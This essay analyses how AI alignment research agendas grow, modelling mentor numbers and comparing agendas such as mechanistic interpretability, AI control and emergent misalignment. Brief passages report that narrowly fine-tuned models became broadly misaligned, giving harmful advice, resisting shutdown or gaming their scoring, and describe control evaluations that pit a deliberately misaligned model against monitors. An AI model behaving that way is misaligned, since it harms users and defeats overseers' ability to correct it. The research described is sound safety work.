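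Someone has to check the results juniors produce. Suppose a senior has eight hours a week to supervise four juniors, each of whom needs one hour for checking results and one for everything else. If AI agents then let each junior produce three times as many results, checking takes three hours per junior. Each junior now needs four hours, so the senior can supervise only two. Those two produce as much as six did before, so total output rises by half with half as many juniors.

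If checking had taken both of the original hours, each junior would now need six, and the senior's total output wouldn't rise. Agents that do the juniors' work therefore help an agenda most when results are easy to check. Theoretical agendas may gain less than empirical ones, unless agents also become good at finding mistakes in arguments.

Agents can save more of the senior's time if they take over part of the mentoring. In the same example, suppose an agent also catches enough errors to cut the checking from three hours to one. Each junior needs two hours again, so the senior can keep all four, and together they produce as much as twelve did before. A junior could use an agent to find a bug or an obvious flaw in an experiment before the weekly meeting. The senior still needs good reason to trust the agent's checks, because an error that both the agent and the junior miss takes longer to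 find later.

Choosing which question to work on will probably be harder to hand over to an agent. Nanda suggests that people train their own judgment about this by predicting experiment results and keeping score, and a mentor can test an agent's judgment the same way. Until the agent predicts well, mentors could give it the debugging and the first check of results, and keep their two hours a week for choosing problems and deciding when to drop them.

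## How quickly juniors become mentors

A shortage of mentors would end quickly if each mentor could train several more within a year or two, but it would last much longer if few juniors ever became mentors or if becoming one took many years.

### A model of how mentors multiply

Let each mentor train *m* juniors a year. A share *p* of those juniors become mentors *L* years later, and a share *d* of mentors leave each year. Next year's mentors are then the ones who stay, plus the earlier juniors who are now ready:

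*M*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *d*) *M*(*t*) + *m* *p* *M*(*t* + 1 − *L*)

If the number of mentors grows by the same factor *g* every year, we can divide both sides by *M*(*t*) to get

*g* = (1 − *d*) + *m* *p* *g*^(1 − *L*)

A longer wait slows growth because this year's new mentors trained under the mentors of *L* years ago, when a growing field had fewer mentors.

The inputs in this table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for alignment.

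| Juniors per mentor a year (*m*) | Share who become mentors (*p*) | Years until they do (*L*) | Mentors leaving each year (*d*) | Growth in mentors a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 3 | 10% | 18% |
| 4 | 20% | 3 | 10% | 34% |
| 4 | 10% | 2 | 10% | 23% |
| 4 | 10% | 3 | 5% | 22% |
| 2 | 10% | 3 | 10% | 7% |

Growing at 18% a year, the number of mentors doubles about every four years. Doubling the share of juniors who become mentors speeds growth much more than promoting them a year sooner. Promoting them sooner may also backfire. If promoting juniors after two years instead of three cuts the share who succeed from 10% to about 8.4%, the number of mentors grows no faster than before.

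The mentor replacement rate is the average number of new mentors that one mentor trains over a career. In this model it is *m* *p* / *d*. A mentor with a 10% chance of leaving each year stays for ten years on average, so in the first row they train 40 juniors, four of whom become mentors. The number of mentors grows only if this rate is above one. The rate doesn't depend on *L*, so slow training can delay growth but can't by itself turn it into decline.

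The equation gives the long-run growth rate, but a new agenda falls short of it at first. With the inputs in the first row, an agenda that starts with ten mentors and no earlier juniors has about eight mentors after two years. The first juniors become mentors in the third year, which brings the number to 11, and by the fifth year there are nearly 16. For the first two years, people in this agenda would correctly report a worsening shortage of mentors, even though the agenda was about to grow quickly.

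Funding also affects how many mentors there will be later, because it limits *m*. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked MATS for 223 juniors, and MATS expected to take 80. If a small budget limits each mentor to two juniors a year instead of four, growth in mentors falls from 18% to 7%. The agenda might then be short of mentors several years later, even if it had plenty of money by then.

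### When an agenda has only one mentor

Averages are misleading for an agenda with a single mentor. If the mentor trains two juniors a year and 10% of juniors become mentors, five years of training produces one new mentor on average. But there is a 35% chance that none of the ten juniors becomes a mentor, and with *d* at 10% there is a 41% chance that the mentor leaves in that time. Any successors would also need a few more years after their training before they could mentor.

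If departures and juniors' successes are independent random events, the agenda has a 46% chance of permanently running out of mentors, even though the equation gives growth of 7% a year and each mentor trains two successors on average. Average growth is positive because some agendas grow enough to make up for the many that die out.

If the mentor takes four juniors a year instead of two, the risk falls to about 20%. If the agenda starts with four mentors who take two juniors each, the risk falls below 5%. A second or third mentor therefore helps a fragile agenda more than you would expect from the number of extra juniors.

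An agenda can also lose its trainees to other agendas. Jesse Hoogland joined Evan Hubinger's MATS stream on deceptive AI, became interested in how AI systems develop during training, and helped start a separate agenda on that. This gave the field a new mentor without adding one to Hubinger's agenda. For a single agenda, *p* should count only the juniors who go on to mentor in that agenda, so it will usually be lower than for the whole field.

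The share of juniors who become Connectors, the people who can start agendas, will be lower still. Ryan Kidd said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that organisations rarely hire Connectors because anyone good at this is already well known and often already leads an organisation. If 2% of juniors learn to set an agenda's direction, a mentor who trains 40 juniors produces on average 0.8 successors in this role. The agenda could then gain supervisors every year while slowly running out of people who can decide what it should work on.

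### How professors replace themselves

Universities have much longer records of who trained whom. *Too Many Ph.D. Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings* (Ghaffarzadegan, Xue and Larson, 2013) takes a measure from epidemiology, the number of new cases that one case causes, and applies it to professors. It finds that an American engineering professor trains an average of 7.8 PhDs over a career. If the number of posts stays the same, only one of them can replace the professor, so 12.8% of graduates can get academic posts.

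This percentage is close to the 10% in the model, but for a different reason. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues derive it from the number of posts, so it would be the same even if every graduate were an excellent supervisor. In alignment, too, *p* may depend on both how many juniors learn to mentor and how many organisations have a place for another mentor. The model leaves out the second factor. If alignment stopped adding posts for mentors, the replacement rate would fall to one, however good the training was.

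The number of PhD graduates per tenure-track post differs a lot between neighbouring disciplines. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* gives averages for 2006 to 2021 that range from 2.5 in architectural engineering to 17.3 in environmental engineering, which would mean posts for about 40% and 6% of graduates. *A Note on PhD Population Growth in Biomedical Sciences* (Ghaffarzadegan, Hawley and colleagues, 2014) estimated 6.3 graduates per post in biomedical science. Alignment agendas could easily differ as much, so one value of *p* for the whole field may not fit any of them well.

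A writer in Discover objected that many PhD graduates don't want to be professors, so training more than one for each professorship isn't necessarily wasteful. The same is true of alignment, where a former fellow who spends a career running good experiments has helped an agenda even if they never supervise anyone.

Mathematics has even better records. In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960, and counted the students each later supervised. The counts fitted a mixture of two groups. Mathematicians with a real opportunity to train students supervised 9.8 on average, and the rest supervised 0.47. These averages stayed roughly constant over the 60 years, but the share of mathematicians in the first group changed a lot, which Malmgren and colleagues attribute to events such as the world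 wars and large increases in academic funding.

This is some evidence for the view that money and employers decide how fast agendas grow. The number of students a typical mentor trained hardly changed, while the chance of becoming a mentor rose and fell with outside events. But the study covers only university mathematics, where people usually needed a post to supervise anyone. People in alignment can mentor alongside another job.

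Malmgren and colleagues also asked whether some mentors are better at producing mentors. They compared the real records with randomised versions that kept each person's graduation date and number of students but shuffled who had trained whom. Students of mentors who trained fewer than three people in total went on to train 37% more students than expected. When a mentor trained ten or more, students from the first third of the mentor's career trained 29% more than expected, and those from the last third trained 31% fewer.

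One possible explanation is that prolific mentors give each student less time as their careers go on. If so, an agenda that relies on one famous mentor for many years might get fewer new mentors from each later cohort. Malmgren and colleagues also suggest that students who want to train many people themselves may seek out prolific mentors who are early in their careers, in which case the mentoring needn't have got worse. The records can't separate these explanations. The 37% also doesn't mean that an agenda should prefer mentors who take very few people, because two students with a 37% advantage count for less than three ordinary students.

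### What share of juniors go on to mentor?

MATS reports that, of alumni who finished before 2025, 80% work directly on AI safety or security and 10% have co-founded active AI safety startups. Someone who has left the field won't mentor in it, so *p* can't be much above 80%. The 10% matches the model's illustrative value by coincidence, since founders don't necessarily mentor and may hire only experienced staff. Alumni can also mentor while working as employees. Nina Panickssery took part in MATS in summer 2023, joined Anthropic as a researcher and has since mentored several cohorts at SPAR and MATS.

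The 80% is also less certain than it looks. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports a survey of alumni from the first four programmes. Only 46% responded, and 78% of the 72 respondents were working on alignment. If none of the non-respondents were still working on alignment, the true share would be 36%. That is surely too pessimistic, but people with successful careers are probably more likely to fill in the survey.

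Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, avoided this problem by collecting 647 profiles from nine fellowships, and also found that about 80% were still in AI safety. But he judged this by eye, without a formal definition of working in AI safety, and included only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. Some readers found the figure surprisingly high, and Clay calls it a rough direction rather than a conclusion. He also estimated that about 30 fellows worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams.

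Alumni who are known to mentor give a very rough lower limit for *p*. The response rate implies that the first four programmes had about 157 alumni. Three of them (Hoogland, Panickssery and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research) have since mentored for MATS, which is 2%. The true share must be higher, because all three are among the few alumni MATS features on its home page. With *p* at 2% and the other inputs as in the first row of the table, the number of mentors would fall by about 2% a year. Someone could narrow the range in a few days by checking the main programmes' mentor lists for former fellows. This would be more useful for predicting a mentor shortage than another survey of where alumni work.

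Even a good count would not show how many of these people became mentors because of their fellowship. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 named greater research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. A stronger CV or a reference helps someone get a job where they might learn to mentor, but it doesn't improve their research taste.

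### How long do they take?

Hobbhahn and Hoogland were fellows in winter 2022–23, and Kidd named both as MATS mentors in an interview around the start of 2026, so they took at most three years to become mentors. Joseph Bloom was one of Nanda's fellows in winter 2023–24 and has since mentored for LASR, another research programme.

These cases make *L* look shorter than it is. MATS only began in late 2021, so anyone who will take eight years to become a mentor is still missing from any list of alumni who mentor. The people who became mentors quickly also weren't beginners. Hobbhahn had done a PhD in machine learning before he founded Apollo, and Bloom had maintained a widely used software package for interpretability. For a fellow straight out of university, *L* might be twice as long.

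In Clay's data, 11% of juniors did a second fellowship, with 7% at MATS and 20% at ERA. This adds some months to their training and uses another mentor's time. One reader thought it perfectly reasonable that some people need six months of support and others only three.

Programmes can give juniors practice at parts of a mentor's job before they are ready for all of it. In winter 2023–24, according to Rocket and colleagues, MATS alumni graded the new cohort's research plans. The earliest of these alumni had started their own fellowships only about two years before. The MATS extension gives juniors more practice, with lighter supervision. Neither grading plans nor doing the extension involves choosing problems for someone else, but both should help senior mentors see who could do that.

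Juniors may be starting to take longer to become mentors. MATS concluded from its interviews in late 2025 that AI automation is raising the bar for what people have to contribute. If AI systems do the routine experiments that juniors used to learn from, a junior might need more years to become better than the AI at judging what to do next. But juniors could also learn faster, since AI lets them try many more ideas in a year. It is too early to tell which effect is larger.

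### Are more people offering to mentor?

Kidd writes in *AI safety undervalues founders* that applications to mentor at MATS are growing by 50% a year and applications from juniors even faster, while "deployed research talent" grows by only 25%. At those rates, the number of would-be mentors would multiply by about five in four years, and the number of researchers by 2.4. Kidd concludes that training programmes and founders are the main limit. He wants the field to be 10 to 100 times as large in eight years, which would take growth of 33% to 78% a year, whereas 25% a year would make it about six times as large.

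If these rates are right, the number of willing mentors isn't the slowest-growing input, which counts against the view that mentors' time is the limit. But Kidd doesn't explain how he measured deployed talent, and mentor applications can grow even if the number of good mentors doesn't. As MATS becomes better known, researchers who already supervise people elsewhere may apply, and MATS rejects a growing share of applicants, who can apply again.

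In the model, if each mentor takes four juniors a year, 34% of juniors would have to become mentors within three years for the number of mentors to grow by 50% a year through training alone. If each mentor takes only two, the share rises to 68%. This seems very high for a field where employers complain that few people can work without supervision. Most of the growth in mentor applications probably came from people who didn't train as juniors in these programmes, or from people who could already mentor but hadn't applied.

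Former juniors who want to mentor at MATS also need its selection committee's approval. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS surveys about 20 to 40 senior researchers, strategists and heads of organisations about the applicants, and mostly follows their ratings, with some extra picks for diversity. A former junior who continues an agenda these people admire therefore has a better chance of becoming a mentor than an equally able one whose agenda they doubt. This selection affects *p*, and small differences in *p* compound into large differences in growth over ten years.

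### Senior researchers from other fields

An agenda can also recruit people who already know how to choose problems and supervise students. Roger Grosse, one of MATS's interpretability mentors, is an associate professor with an h-index of 57. Another mentor, Stephen McAleer, did a PhD and a postdoc in computer science before he worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In MATS's new biosecurity track, one mentor offers strategic direction based on experience in epidemiology, pandemic preparedness and American research policy. Someone with that background can start supervising as soon as they learn how AI changes the problem.

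Recruiting experienced people could make the number of mentors grow much faster. In the first row of the table, each mentor trains four juniors a year. If one of those four places went to an experienced outsider instead, and a quarter of the outsiders became mentors after a year, the number of mentors would grow by 32% a year instead of 18%. These numbers are again only illustrative, but the gain comes from outsiders becoming mentors sooner and more often than juniors do, which is plausible for people who have supervised PhD students.

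Many academics have avoided alignment. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until recently most of them dismissed it as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Academics also have less computing power than companies, and many feel they can't do relevant work without access to the latest models.

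The alignment community has also kept its distance from academia. Krueger reported in 2023 that alignment researchers outside universities gave him three reasons for not publishing in the usual venues: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Alex Altair, who recently recruited a small research team, says it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. That preference is understandable when time is short, but it makes it harder to recruit a professor who has never met anyone in the field.

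The distance seems to be shrinking. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science, with no lack of students. In a 2024 paper, she and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that some researchers in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language) had taken up mechanistic interpretability because students needed advisers and funders needed people to give grants to. These reasons suggest that enough students and money can attract mentors who trained in other fields.

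One objection to using outsiders as mentors is that they may be excellent at running experiments but not know which ones matter for alignment. They would then have to refer many of their juniors' questions to the founder, who would also have to find time to teach the new mentors. This is a serious problem for an agenda whose concepts are still changing, and a smaller one for an agenda whose open questions are published.

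Outsiders may also know things that the people working on the agenda don't. Researchers in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability often reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic work. A mentor from that field could have saved those newcomers some months. But a professor whose career depends on publications may steer juniors towards questions that reviewers like, even if those questions matter less for alignment.

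Pairing an outsider with someone who knows the agenda might give juniors the benefits of both. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, examined the careers of more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. PhD students with several supervisors later supervised more students than those with only one. When the supervisors' expertise was more diverse, their students were more likely to supervise many people later, but also more likely to supervise nobody. An agenda with thirty mentors can absorb that risk, but one with a single mentor calls for more caution because it may not survive long enough to benefit from the successes.

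## Which agendas grew, and what they had in common

The three explanations predict that different agendas will grow, so we can compare them with which agendas did grow. The most useful records are yearly lists of active research in the field. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) updates a list from 2023, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) extends the series by a year. A typical entry describes an agenda, names some of its researchers, funders and recent papers, and estimates how many people work on it in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their week on an agenda count as one.

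### How far to trust the headcounts

For the 2024 list, the compilers spent about an hour on each entry, used only public information, and weren't specialists in most of the agendas. Many of their estimates are ranges as wide as 10 to 50. They also warn that "activity is not the same as progress".

The 2025 list also had some invented details. A commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* found that three papers listed for the commenter's own group had correct links but made-up titles, and that a listed critique of the group's work didn't seem to exist. The commenter suspected that a language model had produced these entries and nobody had caught the mistake. The invented details are a good reason to ignore small differences in headcount between years, though they don't make the headcounts wrong.

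Counts of the whole field have other problems. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts organisations and their staff, and one reader thought it had missed dozens of organisations. Its graph flattens in 2025 only because the data stop in September. Someone looking for signs of a mentor shortage could easily mistake this for a real slowdown.

The choice of headings can affect the growth estimate more than any of this. The 2025 list divides interpretability into 14 headings, whose estimates add up to between 380 and 930 people. Neel Nanda appears under five of them, so the total must count some people several times. The 2023 interpretability estimates added up to about 120, with some headings left blank. By these totals, interpretability at least tripled in two years. But the estimate for mechanistic interpretability alone rose from about 80 to between 100 and 200, so its growth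 could be as little as 25%.

The table tracks nine agendas as consistently as the lists allow. The number of people named in an agenda's first entry roughly indicates how many could supervise others. The column on how well the work divides is a judgement based on whether people outside the founding group could do a project and check its result.

| Agenda | First estimate | Latest estimate | People named at first | How well the work divides | Main funders and employers |
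|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | 80 (2023) | 100–200 (2025) | 7 | Well | AI companies, foundations |
| AI control | 10 (2023) | 5–50 (2025) | 3 | Well | Foundations, later AI companies and the British government |
| Emergent misalignment | New in 2025 | 10–50 (2025) | 9 | Well | Coefficient Giving |
| EleutherAI's interpretability work | 12 (2023) | 6 (2024) | 4 | Well | Technology companies, foundations |
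| Developmental interpretability | 10 (2023) | 10–50 (2025) | 4 | Partly | Several small funders |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 6 (2023) | 10–100 (2025) | 5 | Partly | British government, foundations |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2 (2023) | 3 (2024) | 1 | Badly | Several small funders, British government |
| Natural abstractions | 2 (2023) | 1–10 (2024) | 1 | Badly | EA Funds |
| Brain-like AGI | 1 (2023) | 1–5 (2025) | 1 | Badly | Astera Institute |

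Agendas whose work is easy to divide are mostly larger than those whose work is hard to divide, as the structural view predicts. But each of the small agendas also started with one named researcher, as we would expect if mentors were the limit, and most had little money.

Growth rates are harder to interpret than sizes. Mechanistic interpretability, the field's best-known success, grew by between 12% and 58% a year over the two years, while Ryan Kidd puts growth in the field's research talent at 25%. Mechanistic interpretability may therefore have grown no faster than average in this period, having done most of its growing earlier. The learning-theoretic agenda grew by 50% in one year, but that was an increase of one person.

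### Mechanistic interpretability had everything

Mechanistic interpretability grew out of work by Chris Olah and a few colleagues. By 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several smaller organisations had teams working on it. The seven people named that year included Olah, Nanda and Lee Sharkey, so this agenda began the period with more possible mentors than most others in the table.

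The agenda was also unusually easy to join. By 2023, newcomers could choose from plenty of ready-made projects. The 2024 list of its outputs includes a reading list annotated by Nanda and a list of more than 45 project ideas. Several groups also published trained tools that anyone could use. Juniors could therefore get started without taking much of a senior's time.

Money wasn't a problem either. The 2024 list gives the agenda's funders as "everyone, roughly". The agenda had mentors, divisible work and money all at once, so its size fits all three explanations and we can't use it to choose between them.

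Sparse coding, one part of the agenda, breaks a network's internal activity into many simple features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept that people can recognise. The estimated number of people working on it rose from 10–50 in 2024 to 50–100 in 2025, and its 44 listed papers are the most for any interpretability heading that year. But the critiques listed beside them include a report of negative results whose authors had decided to give the method less priority, and another post declaring that the sparse coding "bubble" had popped.

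Researchers were still producing many papers while some experienced people were losing interest. This suggests that once a method and its tools are public, juniors can keep an agenda going without much help from the seniors who started it. But the papers may instead reflect earlier mentoring, since a project that began in 2024 under an enthusiastic mentor might well appear in 2025, after the mentor had moved on. If output drops sharply within a year or two of the seniors leaving, juniors probably depended on them more than the 2025 figures suggest.

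The episode is also relevant to the earlier disagreement about whether a hundred people could find useful work in interpretability, since a hundred people did find work there. Some of the critics doubt that sparse coding was the right work, but they object to the method's results rather than the number of people using it.

### Three agendas built on mathematics

Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside a network during training. Its mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which describes how the shape of a learning problem affects what a network learns. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician, and Jesse Hoogland, the former MATS fellow, are among its leaders, and much of the work takes place at the organisation Timaeus.

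In 2023 the agenda had about 10 people, four of them named, and $145,000 in funding. By the end of 2024, its publicly announced funding had reached $700,050, nearly five times as much, but its staff had not clearly grown. The headcount estimate was "10+?", and one more person was named alongside the original four.

This seems to count against the view that money determines growth, but the first sum came to only $14,500 per person. Some of the original ten were presumably living on other income or working for very little. The later grants may have gone mostly towards paying them properly, which is eventually necessary to keep people. If so, staff numbers should grow after the pay problem is solved, and the 2025 estimate of 10–50 is at least compatible with that.

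The leaders also tried to make the subject easier to learn, and by 2024 they had published exercises and an introduction in dialogue form. Their research method helps too. They first study an idealised network, then work out a large-scale quantity to measure, and finally measure it in real models to see whether they can interpret what they find. The first two steps need a good grasp of the theory, but several people can do the last one at once on different models and compare results.

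The 2025 heading covers the study of how networks learn in general, including papers by people who may never have spoken to anyone at Timaeus, which could explain part of the wider estimate. But Hoogland and Murfet also appear under data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to particular training examples, so the heading misses some of their influence and may understate how much their agenda has grown.

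Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims at a mathematical theory of what it means for an agent to be aligned with a person, which researchers could use to work out how to train such an agent. Kosoy was the only person named under the agenda in 2023. In 2024 a second person was named, and the estimated number of people working on it rose from two to three. The 2024 outputs also include introductory lectures. Kosoy says her mentoring at MATS led to one hire. If that hire is the second person named, her mentoring may have produced most of the visible growth.

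Supporters of the structural view would expect roughly this when one person understands the whole theory, but the agenda also had very little money. Its announced funding for 2023 and 2024 was $123,000, or about $25,000 per person-year. Redwood Research, where AI control began, had about $340,000 per person-year, though it spent some of that on other projects. With so little money to hire people, it is hard to test whether the theory could absorb more of them.

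The funders also changed. In 2023 they included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and MATS. By 2024 the institute had become a policy organisation, and the listed funders were EA Funds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a British government agency. The agenda survived this change without shrinking, but it had only two or three people, so it could hardly have shrunk much without ending.

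John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions starts from the hypothesis that there are a few especially useful ways to summarise the world, and that many different minds learn them. If so, researchers might find a model's concept of deception, translate it into words and step in when the model uses it. Wentworth was the only person listed in 2023, three others joined him in 2024, and a fifth person appeared in 2025. The estimate went from 2 to a range of 1–10, so the change could be anything from a halving to a fivefold increase.

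The agenda's papers show why it may be hard to join. One of the three listed for 2024 reports that natural latents, the agenda's proposed mathematical definition of an abstraction, are not robust to tiny mixtures. That finding is useful, but a junior researcher who had spent three months building on the definition might have had to start again. Wentworth is also listed in 2024 under corrigibility (the study of how to build AI systems that accept correction), so he was dividing his time between at least two agendas.

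The agenda with four leaders, more money and an experimental side became the largest of the three. We can't tell from the lists which of those advantages mattered most. The best comparison would be a theoretical agenda with one leader and a few million dollars, but none of the three is close to that.

### Paying established outsiders

The guaranteed-safe agenda does have millions of dollars in funding. It aims to have AI systems prove mathematically that the plans or programs they produce are safe. In one version, researchers build a detailed model of the world, people state which outcomes are unacceptable, and a separate checker lets the AI act only if the proof holds. David Dalrymple, usually known as davidad, developed this version, called Open Agency Architecture.

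In 2023 about five people were working on davidad's agenda, and about one more on a similar proposal by Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund ambitious research, then took up davidad's agenda as its Safeguarded AI programme. Very roughly £50 million was available, or about £10 million for each person who had been working on the agenda.

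ARIA paid people who already ran research groups or had long careers in relevant subjects. It could not have spent that sum by waiting for davidad to train juniors. The researchers named in 2024 include Alessandro Abate, Ohad Kammar and Fabio Zanassi, all academics, alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most senior people in AI. The estimate rose to 10–50 people in 2024 and 10–100 in 2025.

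This is the strongest case for the view that money and employers determine how fast agendas grow. One person's idea gained many possible supervisors within about a year, far sooner than juniors could have trained to supervise.

The evidence has two weaknesses. First, the 2024 entry merges proposals that had separate entries the year before, and it adds famous researchers who had their own reasons for doing this work. If Bengio and Russell would have done it anyway, their involvement is not growth from ARIA's money. Second, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* describes the agenda as a multi-team one "with some big differences". The teams share a broad goal, but some may be pursuing questions that davidad would not have chosen.

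Davidad also wrote a long thesis explaining the programme's goals and the reasons for them, as supporters of the structural view would recommend. A professor of logic could read it and see where their expertise might fit, without months of conversation. Because the money and a good written plan arrived together, we can't give all the credit to the money.

The 2025 entry lists five papers, compared with 44 for sparse coding. The count may understate work on programming languages and formal logic, which often appears in places alignment researchers don't search, and theoretical work can take years. But if the count stays low despite the large number of people involved, one possible explanation is that outsiders are waiting for the few people who understand how the parts of the agenda fit together.

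ARIA is also listed among the 2024 funders of Kosoy's agenda, which still had only about three people that year. ARIA therefore supported one agenda that grew and another that hardly did, though the amounts were probably very different. A later estimate of the size of Kosoy's agenda would be useful, since her shortage of money should have eased.

### Growth with few mentors of its own

Emergent misalignment grew fastest. Researchers found that training a language model on one narrow antisocial task could make it broadly misaligned. It might give harmful advice or resist being shut down, although nobody had trained it to do either. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others at a small organisation called Truthful AI led the early work. By the end of 2025, the agenda had an estimated 10–50 people working on it and more than $1 million in funding.

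*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 17 papers and posts for this agenda, with 15 different lead authors. Many of these projects change one part of the original experiment. One tests whether reasoning models behave the same way, another trains a model on harmless tasks in which it games the scoring, and a third uses unusual aesthetic preferences instead of antisocial behaviour. Such a project requires a model, some training data and a set of questions to ask the model after training. Other people can repeat the test if they doubt the result. Betley and Daniel Tan also published a list of open problems, so newcomers didn't have to ask someone for a problem to work on.

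Truthful AI's staff could not have closely supervised all these projects, so at least some of the lead authors must have worked independently or had a mentor elsewhere. This is probably the most important lesson of the case. When a project doesn't require a special understanding of the agenda, a good mentor from interpretability or general machine learning can supervise it. Growth then still takes mentors' time, but most of the field's mentors can provide it, although very few people specialise in the agenda.

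Mentors who take up a new agenda have less time for their old ones. If ten mentors each moved one junior from sparse coding to emergent misalignment, the second agenda would gain ten people without the field growing. A sudden increase like this may therefore reflect how easily people can move between agendas rather than how many the field can train.

AI control took longer to spread. Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt and their colleagues at Redwood wanted to know whether people could safely use an AI system that was trying to harm them. To test a set of safety measures, they secretly replace the model with one they made misaligned on purpose, then simulate a scenario. The simulation ends when the misaligned model causes a catastrophe, the safety measures confidently identify it, or the task finishes without harm.

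This gives researchers an unusually clear score. One team can improve the attacks while another improves the defences, and neither has to share Redwood's philosophy of alignment. Even so, the estimate was about 10 people in 2023 and 9 in 2024, when everyone listed worked at or with Redwood. By 2025 the list also included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, and the estimate had widened to 5–50.

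Good structure alone therefore didn't produce rapid growth in the first year, even though Redwood also had money, with $6.4 million announced for 2023 and 2024. The list became much broader only when large employers took an interest. They brought their own staff and presumably their own managers, so Redwood's three or four best-known researchers didn't have to train everyone. Researchers also published ControlArena, a shared set of test environments, which would have made it easier for new teams to start.

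This growth could be credited to employers, who supplied the people, but they could join so easily because the work divides well. If control had depended on a theory that only Shlegeris and Greenblatt understood, four more employers would probably have meant four more teams that needed time with those two.

### Mentors without growth

If mentors were all an agenda needed, agendas with capable and willing mentors should rarely fail. *Appendices to the live agendas*, which accompanied the 2023 list, includes a "graveyard" of ideas that seemed dead, among them market-making, Evan Hubinger's scheme for overseeing AI systems.

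Hubinger was willing to mentor, and supervised juniors in both the trial that became MATS and a later stream on deceptive AI. His work at Anthropic on deliberately creating misaligned models for others to study belongs to an area that had an estimated 10–50 people in 2024. So one of his ideas attracted people while another did not, and the reason must lie in the ideas themselves or in what funders and juniors thought of them.

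However, market-making may have been abandoned because Hubinger, its only mentor, had no time for it. His hours were limited, and if he thought deceptive AI was more important, he would naturally have spent them on that. A list of abandoned ideas doesn't show whether the mentor or the juniors gave up first. Hubinger's own account of why he moved on would be more useful than another headcount.

Some agendas that appear to have failed may also still be active. According to the same list, debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge who is right, had moved to other names. In 2025 debate had its own entry again, with six papers and researchers from Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute, so it would have been a mistake to count it as a failed agenda in 2023.

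EleutherAI, a research group that grew out of an online community of volunteers, is harder to explain in any of these ways. In 2023 it had about 12 full-time equivalents on interpretability and roughly 50 part-time volunteers. By 2024 the estimate was 6 full-time equivalents, with no mention of volunteers. Yet it had several experienced researchers, worked on problems that are easy to divide among people, and had announced $2.6 million in funding. It may have spent the money on other projects or chosen to stay small, or the two estimates may have counted different people. Its researchers kept publishing, and several of their papers appear in the 2025 list, so a fall in headcount needn't mean the research was failing.

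Steven Byrnes's work on brain-like AGI is an example of a steady agenda with one researcher. Byrnes wants to understand the brain circuits behind human social instincts, in the hope that something similar could make AI systems care about people. The agenda had an estimated one person in 2023, one in 2024 and 1–5 in 2025, and the Astera Institute supported him in all three years. He has published a great deal, including yearly plans, so anyone interested can follow his work, but nothing in the lists suggests that he wanted a team. If nobody was trying to enlarge the agenda, its size is weak evidence about what stops agendas growing, and the same may be true of some other small agendas.

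Bengio's plan for a "Scientist AI", which would predict and explain without pursuing goals of its own, is newer and may be a better test because it has had a famous mentor and many interested funders from the beginning. Bengio has supervised many students, and in 2025 the agenda had an estimated 1–10 people and six listed funders, including ARIA, the Gates Foundation and Coefficient Giving. If it is still that small in 2027, a lack of money or of an experienced mentor will not be a convincing explanation, and the difficulty of dividing the work will seem more probable.

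### Why the comparison can't identify the cause

An agenda's number of mentors is partly a result of its growth. Of the eleven researchers named under mechanistic interpretability's main heading in 2025, only three were among the seven named in 2023. Some of the others were already senior in 2023, but an agenda with 80 people will usually produce more new supervisors than one with two, even if supervision didn't help the larger one grow. Someone surveying agendas in 2025 would find that the large ones have many mentors and might wrongly conclude that the mentors came first.

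The possible causes also tend to occur together. Divisible projects yield papers quickly, and the papers attract funders. The funders pay for juniors, some of whom become mentors. By the time anyone counts, the agenda has all of these advantages. To separate them, we would need cases where only some are present, such as well-funded theories with several capable mentors, or divisible work that no foundation will pay for. The table has very few such cases. Guaranteed-safe AI comes closest to the first kind, but its estimate of 10–100 is too wide to be of much use.

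The lists also leave out most failures. An agenda could enter the 2023 list only if the compilers had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. Someone who spent a year looking for juniors, found none and took another job would probably not appear. Agendas that failed for lack of money might disappear sooner than those that failed for lack of mentors, because an unpaid founder has to leave while an overworked one can carry on alone. The lists would then make a shortage of mentors look more common than it is.

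Other agendas change so much that it is hard to say whether they survived. Shard theory, which models an agent's values as a collection of competing influences, had about four people in 2023. By 2024 it had become mostly experimental, with Alex Turner still involved and several new people. The next year two of the new people, Alex Cloud and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, published their own agenda on training networks so that particular abilities end up in particular parts, where researchers can remove them. The 2025 list includes this work under "unlearning", a category with an estimated 10–50 people.

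Shard theory, a small theoretical agenda, seems to have grown very little itself. But the people behind it moved on to work that is easier to divide among researchers, and some of those who joined them soon had an agenda of their own. This gives some support to the view that mentors can train successors quickly, though Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler may not have been beginners when they joined.

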